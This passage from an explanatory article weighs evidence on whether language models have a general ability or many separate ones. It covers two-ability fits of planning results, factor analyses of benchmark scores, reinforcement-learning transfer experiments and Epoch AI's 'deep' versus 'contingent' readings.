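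P = σ(θ₁ + θ₂ − d), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)),

θ₁ and θ₂ are the abilities and d is the question's difficulty. In a *non-compensatory* model, the question has a separate difficulty for each ability, and the model must clear both:

P = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂).

Suppose all the difficulties are zero. The two formulas then give very different results for a lopsided model.

| | θ₁ | θ₂ | Compensatory | Non-compensatory |
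|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced model | 1 | 1 | 88% | 53% |
| Lopsided model | 4 | −2 | 88% | 12% |
| Lopsided model after more training in its stronger ability | 6 | −2 | 98% | 12% |

Huang and colleagues fitted both kinds of model to the answers of 11 language models from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families. Each language model answered both directly and after step-by-step reasoning, and most also worked in an agent harness with files for notes. In the table below, AIC and BIC penalize poor fit and extra parameters, so lower is better. The last column shows the error on held-out answers.

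| Abilities | Type | AIC | BIC | Held-out error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 21,245 | 21,460 | 0.357 |
| 2 | Compensatory | 23,033 | 23,462 | 0.353 |
| 2 | Non-compensatory | 20,978 | 21,408 | 0.325 |
| 3 | Non-compensatory | 22,824 | 23,468 | 0.321 |
| 4 | Non-compensatory | 24,773 | 25,632 | 0.319 |

The fit with two non-compensatory abilities has the lowest AIC and BIC, but the BIC result depends on the sample size used in its penalty. The published BIC values imply a sample size of nine. If the sample size were instead the roughly 30 combinations of language model and answering method, BIC would favour a single ability. Held-out error, which involves no such penalty, fell clearly when a second ability was added in non-compensatory form. It barely changed when the second ability was compensatory or when there were more than two abilities.

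Huang and colleagues call the first ability *operational reasoning*, which covers single actions and their effects. The second, *structural enumeration*, covers what is possible or unavoidable across the whole problem. A regression shows how each ability changed with the language model's size and the way it answered.

| Change | Operational reasoning | Structural enumeration |
|---|---|---|
| One unit of log model size | +4.34 | +0.07 |
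| Step-by-step reasoning instead of a direct answer | +1.81 | −0.39 |
| Agent harness with note files instead of a direct answer | +1.97 | −1.19 |

Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first ability but had almost no effect on the second, or even harmed it. This is stronger evidence against a single planning ability than the fit statistics are, because if one ability governed both kinds of question, larger models should have improved at both. Finding two abilities would not rule out a general one, since theories of human intelligence often place broad abilities beneath *g*.

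The models could often recognize answers that they couldn't find. When asked which action could never become available, they were right 2.9% of the time with open-ended answers and about 66% of the time with four options, where guessing would give 25%. A multiple-choice planning test would therefore greatly overstate their ability to find such actions themselves.

To test their interpretation, Huang and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-27B a complete and correct list of the reachable states. Its accuracy on questions about reachable facts rose from 56.9% to 70.0%. Irrelevant text of the same length made no difference, and a misleading list lowered accuracy by 23 points. When the model had to write its own program to produce the list, accuracy fell to 35.4%. For these questions, the difficulty does seem to be listing the reachable states. The list did not help with questions about facts that must be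 true at some point in every plan, where accuracy went from 53.8% to 52.3%, but a general-purpose memory of earlier attempts raised it to 65.4%. The second ability may therefore be less unified than its name suggests.

The study tested only open models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that larger or differently trained models may behave differently. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success on large competition tasks makes that plausible but doesn't prove it. None of the eight kinds of question requires a complete plan, and a model can write a valid plan without considering every possibility, for instance by putting all the blocks on the table first.

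### Why scores can rise together without a common cause

A general factor describes correlations between models' scores on different tasks. Calling it a general ability implies that one thing inside the models causes those correlations, but they could have other causes.

The most obvious reason that scores on different tasks could correlate without a shared ability is time, since newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything. Suppose developers improve mathematics and customer service through separate work, and scores on both rise by 10 points a year. Individual models scatter around each trend independently, with a standard deviation of 5 points. Among models spread evenly over four years, the two scores will correlate at 0.84. Among models released within a single year, the correlation will be only 0.25.

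Krakauer tested how much of the general factor comes from such trends. In a sample of 19 models and five benchmarks, the first component explained 90% of the variation. Release date alone accounted for 47% to 72% of the variation, depending on the benchmark. After he removed a straight-line trend from every benchmark, the first component still explained 77%, so time alone cannot explain the general factor. But his correction doesn't remove differences in size and training cost between models released at the same time, which may also make some models better than others on every benchmark.

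Shared training data may also explain why benchmark scores correlate. Developers train their models on overlapping collections of internet text, and they know which benchmarks customers will look at. Even with no shared data, tests can correlate because they draw on some of the same small skills, as Godfrey Thomson argued about human tests in 1916. Suppose there are 100 unrelated skills and each test uses 50 of them at random. Two tests will share about 25 skills, so their scores will correlate at about 25/50, or 0.5, and a general factor will appear even though no single skill is general.

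Krakauer also examined the correlations that remained after removing the general factor (the first component). Difficult mathematics and science questions were still positively correlated (+0.59), as were school arithmetic and coding (+0.53), while most other pairs became negatively correlated. He takes this as a sign of specialised abilities that the general factor conceals. The positive correlations may well reflect such abilities, but the negative ones are mostly a mathematical consequence of removing the factor. With five tests that contribute about equally, removing it forces the average remaining correlation to about −1/4, and he found −0.24.

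Krakauer's other main result is that the first component's share of the variation fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024, when reasoning models appeared. This would suggest that models are becoming more specialised, but the later group contains only four models, and he treats the result as provisional.

### Why a human general factor need not carry over

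Psychologists have tested the general intelligence factor, *g*, in ways that nobody has matched for language models. Independently built sets of tests rank people in nearly the same order on *g*, which also predicts education, health and performance at work. Psychologists still disagree about whether *g* causes the correlations between test scores or only summarizes them.

The populations are also very different. People in a psychological study are a sample of one species, whereas developers design each generation of models to beat the last on the same tests. The factor describes differences between test-takers, so it depends on who is in the sample. It can separate weak models from strong ones without describing how any one model works.

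Human tests may not cover the right abilities for AI. Psychologists spent decades making sure that these tests covered the main ways people differ. The *ADELE technical blog* argues that AI may need a different range of tests, just as children need different tests from adults, and points to the conflicting results so far. A 2023 study found three factors in language models (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilić and Gignac found one general factor.

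Ilić and Gignac doubt that their factor is intelligence in Chollet's sense. Krakauer reports that they prefer the term "artificial general achievement", because the tests mostly reward acquired knowledge and show little about how well a model solves new problems.

### Training on one task and testing on another

An experiment can provide stronger evidence of a cause than a correlation can. If agent tasks share an underlying ability, training a model on one should improve its performance on the others.

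Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, used reinforcement learning to train two small Qwen models in one of five environments at a time, then tested them in all five. Here are the score changes for the larger model, which has 7 billion parameters.

| Training environment | Change in that environment | Average change in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | +57.9 | +4.8 |
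| SearchQA (answering questions with search results) | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft (making items in a game) | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI (moving around a grid) | +21.8 | −3.2 |

The model seems to have learned mostly about each environment and only a little about acting as an agent in general. On average, it gained 41.5 points in the environment where it trained and 3.4 points in other environments. Training on BabyAI cut its WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. Within an environment, training carried over well to harder tasks. After training only on easy WebShop tasks, the model scored 60 points higher on the hard ones.

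In early experiments for *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) saw scores rise in the training environment but fall in unfamiliar ones. They then studied what makes training carry over better, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and four environments. The best training environments gave the model more information to sort through and required more planning. Surface similarity was not the main factor. Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, prepared the model better for simulated laboratory work than the household tasks in ALFWorld did, although household tasks look much more like laboratory work. Adding irrelevant details to the model's observations also helped, which is direct evidence that the amount of information matters. The evidence that planning matters comes from a comparison of only four environments.

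How well training transfers also depends on the subject. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey of training environments, reports that training in mathematics, coding and science improves performance in other areas, probably because pretraining data contains a lot of all three. Training in abstract logic hardly helps in other areas. Training only on very hard mathematics can make a model much worse at simple programming.

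These results come from small models that mostly trained in one environment. Xi and colleagues got consistently good results when they trained on a mix of several environments, which is closer to what AI companies do. But good performance in the environments a model trained in is not evidence that it can transfer a skill to new ones.

### Two ways to read the same scores

Benchmark scores would look much the same in two possible worlds that Epoch AI describes. In the "deep" one, a single ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers improve everything by improving that ability. In the "contingent" one, models have many separate abilities, and developers improve them all because customers want them all.

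The best argument that the metrics track general intelligence is that models can do so much they weren't separately trained to do. Early language models learned to predict ordinary web text, then beat systems that specialists had built for particular language tasks. The general factor remains after correcting for time, scores on exam questions predict success in customer service, and the best models no longer fail at ARC Prize's hidden games. The poor transfer results are also compatible with this view, because a small model trained in one environment can succeed by learning its quirks, while a large model trained in thousands may find it easier to learn what they have in common.

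There is also historical evidence for the contingent world. AlphaGo was better at go than any person and could do nothing else. AI companies now invest heavily in specialised training data for individual industries, which would make little sense if improvement in one area readily spread to the rest. Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, and its models became unusually good at agent tasks without becoming unusually good at advanced mathematics. In the experiments that measured transfer directly, little of the improvement carried over.

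The contingent reading explains the evidence about agents somewhat better, because it predicts both the weak transfer and the separate component for agent tasks. It explains the early language models less well. A mixture is more likely than either extreme, with broad abilities coming from pretraining and narrower ones from later training on particular tasks.

Epoch AI suggests that it could help to find an unusual task that no model has trained on and see whether general capability predicts success at it. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what the models have seen, which is also a problem for Chollet's definition. The answer would matter most for work that developers have not yet targeted. In a contingent world, models could keep improving at everything that companies pay to train them on, while their scores would still poorly predict how well they do other tasks.
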